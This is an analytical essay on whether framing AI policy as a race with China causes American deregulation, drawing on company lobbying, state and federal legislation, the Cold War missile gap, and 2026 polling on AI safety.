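Abiri makes the fullest case that the framing changes policy. He calls the underlying doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove, so a country should win first and regulate later. He argues that the doctrine makes sense only if three things are true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
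- Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- Reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites Stanford University figures on a ranking in which users compare chatbots. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

Abiri also sees the doctrine influencing Chinese policy. A draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering any service. The final version dropped that requirement but kept the security assessments and content rules. Abiri admits that outsiders have to infer what Chinese officials intended, and a wish for economic growth would explain the change just as well.

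He writes that the race framing "drives" deregulation, but also that the framing persists because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want simple stories. If those interests are strong enough to sustain the framing, they might produce deregulation without it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a longer lead leaves room for more safety, so a government that was really reasoning from the contest should change its mind about safety as its estimate of the lead changes. American officials have drawn the same conclusion from opposite estimates. Hegseth believes that the United States is ahead and must hurry. When DeepSeek's R1 made the race look close, David Sacks said this proved Trump right to have revoked Biden's AI order. R1 can't have caused the revocation, because DeepSeek released it that same day and Republicans had promised the revocation months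 earlier. If both a long lead and a short one are reasons to remove rules, the size of the lead doesn't decide the matter.

### Companies and the China argument

In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House their suggestions for the Action Plan. In the passages Abiri quotes, each company tied its requests to rivalry or national security.

| Company | How it described the contest | What it asked for |
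|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a patchwork of state laws |
| **Google** | A "global AI competition" | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| **Anthropic** | China's efforts to build "powerful dual-use AI systems" | A government able to assess any powerful model quickly, and fewer barriers to deployment |
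| **Amazon** | "Economic and national security interests" | Policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" |

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, where OpenAI even cited China as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. OpenAI would presumably want looser copyright rules without the rivalry with China. But Anthropic cited the same rivalry in asking for more testing, so companies do not always use the China argument to seek less oversight.

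Companies have argued this way for years. According to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

A lobbyist could use the contest framing only to justify a policy they already wanted, and the framing could still lead a legislator to support it. Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, somebody in government is responding to the mention of China.

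It is less clear how well the race framing persuades legislators. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were. A year later, when talk of a race with China had increased, he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

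In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, had said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once he saw he would lose. Even so, the China argument did not persuade a Republican Senate to keep the ban, the measure for which advocates had pressed that argument hardest.

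The slowdown debate of September 2026 tested the lobbying explanation. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a slowdown, but Trump refused because he saw AI leadership as a contest with China. If he had simply been repeating what the leading companies wanted, he should have changed his position when they did.

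But other companies and investors still wanted few rules, and the money already committed to politics was not redirected when the chief executives changed their position. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that help China gain superiority. So lobbying can't be the whole explanation, though it may well be part of it.

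### Party, growth and the rivalry itself

A change of governing party explains some of the shift in American policy. The framing can't explain the difference between the parties, because both use it. Biden said in his farewell address that America, and not China, must lead the world in AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China", much as Cruz did. Yet House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September 2026 to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

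Party can't explain changes within one administration, though. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order Trump signed in June on early access to models as a sharp change of direction. Neither the party in power nor the rival had changed. The most likely cause is that models had become better at breaking into computer networks, since the order is about that ability. A government that constantly talks about a race can apparently still respond to a new danger.

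The two administrations also drew opposite conclusions about chips from the same rivalry. Biden's officials restricted sales to China because they feared that whoever built AGI first would gain a permanent advantage. Some of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips. Calling the rivalry a race therefore determines very little about policy until someone defines winning.

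Some decisions that weakened AI safety had little to do with China. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, targeted all recently hired federal employees for dismissal. Rendall and colleagues note that this included most of the government's AI specialists, some of whom worked on safety. A government trying to win an AI race would be unlikely to dismiss its AI specialists.

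A state can also oppose regulation because it hopes for economic growth, even if it has no rival. In Paris in February 2025, Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. The first argument would hold even if there were no such regimes, and India makes a version of it without mentioning its military rivals.

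In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the idea comes largely from officials and policy experts who see AI as vital to national security. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes much of the race story but accepts that the competition is real. Describing the rivalry differently wouldn't settle the dispute over Taiwan, and two armies preparing to fight over it would both want better AI.

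Still, whether a rival's capability is threatening depends on what people believe about the rival. The political scientist Alexander Wendt pointed out in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threatened the United States less than five North Korean ones. Americans would not call a British lead in AI a national emergency. Their trust in Britain rests on decades of British conduct, so a speechwriter could not quickly destroy it or create the same trust in China. Language probably has more influence on specific beliefs, such as whether China is secretly trying to build superintelligence, because hardly anyone can check them.

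### The missile gap

Americans held such a belief between 1957 and 1961, when they mistakenly thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Historians now have the intelligence estimates, the true figures and the record of what the government did when it learned the truth.

| Date of estimate | American intelligence on Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| **August 1958** | The Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
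| **June 1961** | It has 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force says about 120, while the Army and Navy say only a few |
| **September 1961** | It has 10 to 25 launchers |
| **True figure, 1961** | 4 |

The June estimate bears on the lobbying explanation. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figure, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. All three worked from much the same evidence. They need not have been lying, since people readily believe what suits them when the evidence is thin. Rendall and colleagues compare today's AI companies to groups in past rivalries that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated foreign threats.

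Belief in the missile gap did influence policy. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because spy planes had found no sign of one, and he turned down the crash programme that his critics demanded. He couldn't explain why without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. Eisenhower, who doubted the threat, thus showed more restraint than his opponents would have.

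When the belief in a missile gap collapsed in 1961, it became possible to test whether that belief had caused the American buildup or only justified it. In February Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles anyway. By September the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missiles to a few dozen at most, and the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

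McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviet Union planned to build. His explanation differs from the one this evidence might suggest, that the gap was a pretext. The satellites had corrected the count of existing missiles, but there was still fear about how many might follow. McNamara had an interest in presenting the build-up as an honest mistake, and there were other pressures in 1961, including a crisis over Berlin and a Congress that wanted even more missiles. But his account makes sense, because a missile programme takes years and a government has to guess what it will face at the end.

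The belief that the United States was behind in missiles also helped to make that true. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year, partly to make up the difference, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States.

If AI follows this pattern, proving that China isn't racing to superintelligence would not be enough to change American policy. Officials would also need some assurance that China won't start next year, and AI projects can change direction faster than missile programmes.

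### When rivals feared the same disaster

The Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments, and within a year they had agreed on the hotline and the 1963 test ban, though each still regarded the other as its main enemy.

Ronald Reagan's first term is a better test, because his view of the danger changed before his opponent did. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of an American attack. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the dangers the two countries shared, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

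Reagan also continued his military build-up, and at Reykjavik in 1986 he gave up a chance at very deep nuclear cuts because he would not accept the limits Gorbachev wanted on missile defence. A stronger fear of shared disaster made him more willing to negotiate, but he still wanted an advantage.

Rivals have also cooperated against common dangers when a race was most intense. In 1959, at the height of the missile gap, Soviet doctors gave millions of children a polio vaccine made from strains that the American scientist Albert Sabin had sent them. The two countries later supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. These measures barely affected the military balance, so states could accept them at almost any value of *w*. They are evidence against the idea that a competitive outlook blocks cooperation in general, but they don't show how many of the more demanding measures it blocked.

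### What the public wants

A democratic government might talk about a race because voters want it to win one. American voters don't seem especially keen. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) presents in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, large majorities wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give the figures:

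| View of US adults, October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Its pace is about right | 27% |
| It is developing too slowly | 8% |
| Keeping AI under human control is highly important for the government | About 80% |
| Promoting innovation is highly important | About half |
| Competing with China is highly important | Slightly under half |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | 67% |

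Concern about the pace of AI development crosses party lines. So Trump is not following public opinion when he refuses a slowdown because of China, although he may expect few people to vote on the issue. But people in the poll rated each aim separately and did not have to choose between them, so someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might still oppose slowing down if China carried on.

Other surveys link support for slowing or regulating AI to perceived risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used 2023 survey data from 1,099 Americans and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries on whether AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so the publics of the two main rivals were among the most supportive.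 People who thought AI very risky were again more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference.

These are correlations, so fear of AI may lead people to favour regulation, or people who already favour regulation may be readier to see risks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also reports an experiment in which respondents compared regulatory schemes with different features. The experiment can show which rules people prefer, but not whether talk of a race changes their preference.

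Research on trade addresses the question more directly. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim described trade policies to a representative sample of Americans and varied at random which country gained and which lost. Respondents cared more about gains to Americans than about gains to foreigners. Some, especially those who saw trade as a competition between countries, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. In the formula, their *w* was above 0, and a competitive outlook was associated with a higher *w*.

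That supports the idea that people who see a contest judge agreements differently. It is only indirect evidence about AI policy, because Mutz and Kim randomised the gains and losses rather than the competitive outlook, jobs are easier to divide than safety, and ordinary citizens don't negotiate treaties.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct experiment would randomly give officials one of two briefings. Both would describe the same model, danger and drawbacks of delay, but one would open with China's progress. The officials would then say whether they supported a pause, published tests or secret tests. If the framing mattered as the formula suggests, support should fall most for the measures they had been undecided about.

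Such an experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 40 percent. Congress has only 535 members, so researchers would have to rely on staff, former officials or military officers.

Internal records would help more, particularly drafts and minutes that show when officials began discussing China. If officials cut the early access period in Trump's order from 90 days to 30 after seeing an estimate of the American lead, the lead probably influenced the decision. The lead didn't influence it if they had already settled on 30 days when someone added China to the talking points. Researchers may have to wait decades for these records, as they did for the missile estimates.

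Governments could supply some evidence now by making a conditional offer. A government that refuses a slowdown only because it expects its rival to carry on can safely promise to slow down if the rival verifiably does too, since the promise commits it to nothing until then. A government that wants to stay ahead whatever its rival does, or that is using the rival as an excuse, has good reason to avoid this promise, because the rival might accept. None of the public statements from the summits of 2026 contained such an offer. By early October, after agreeing to a dialogue with Xi, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).
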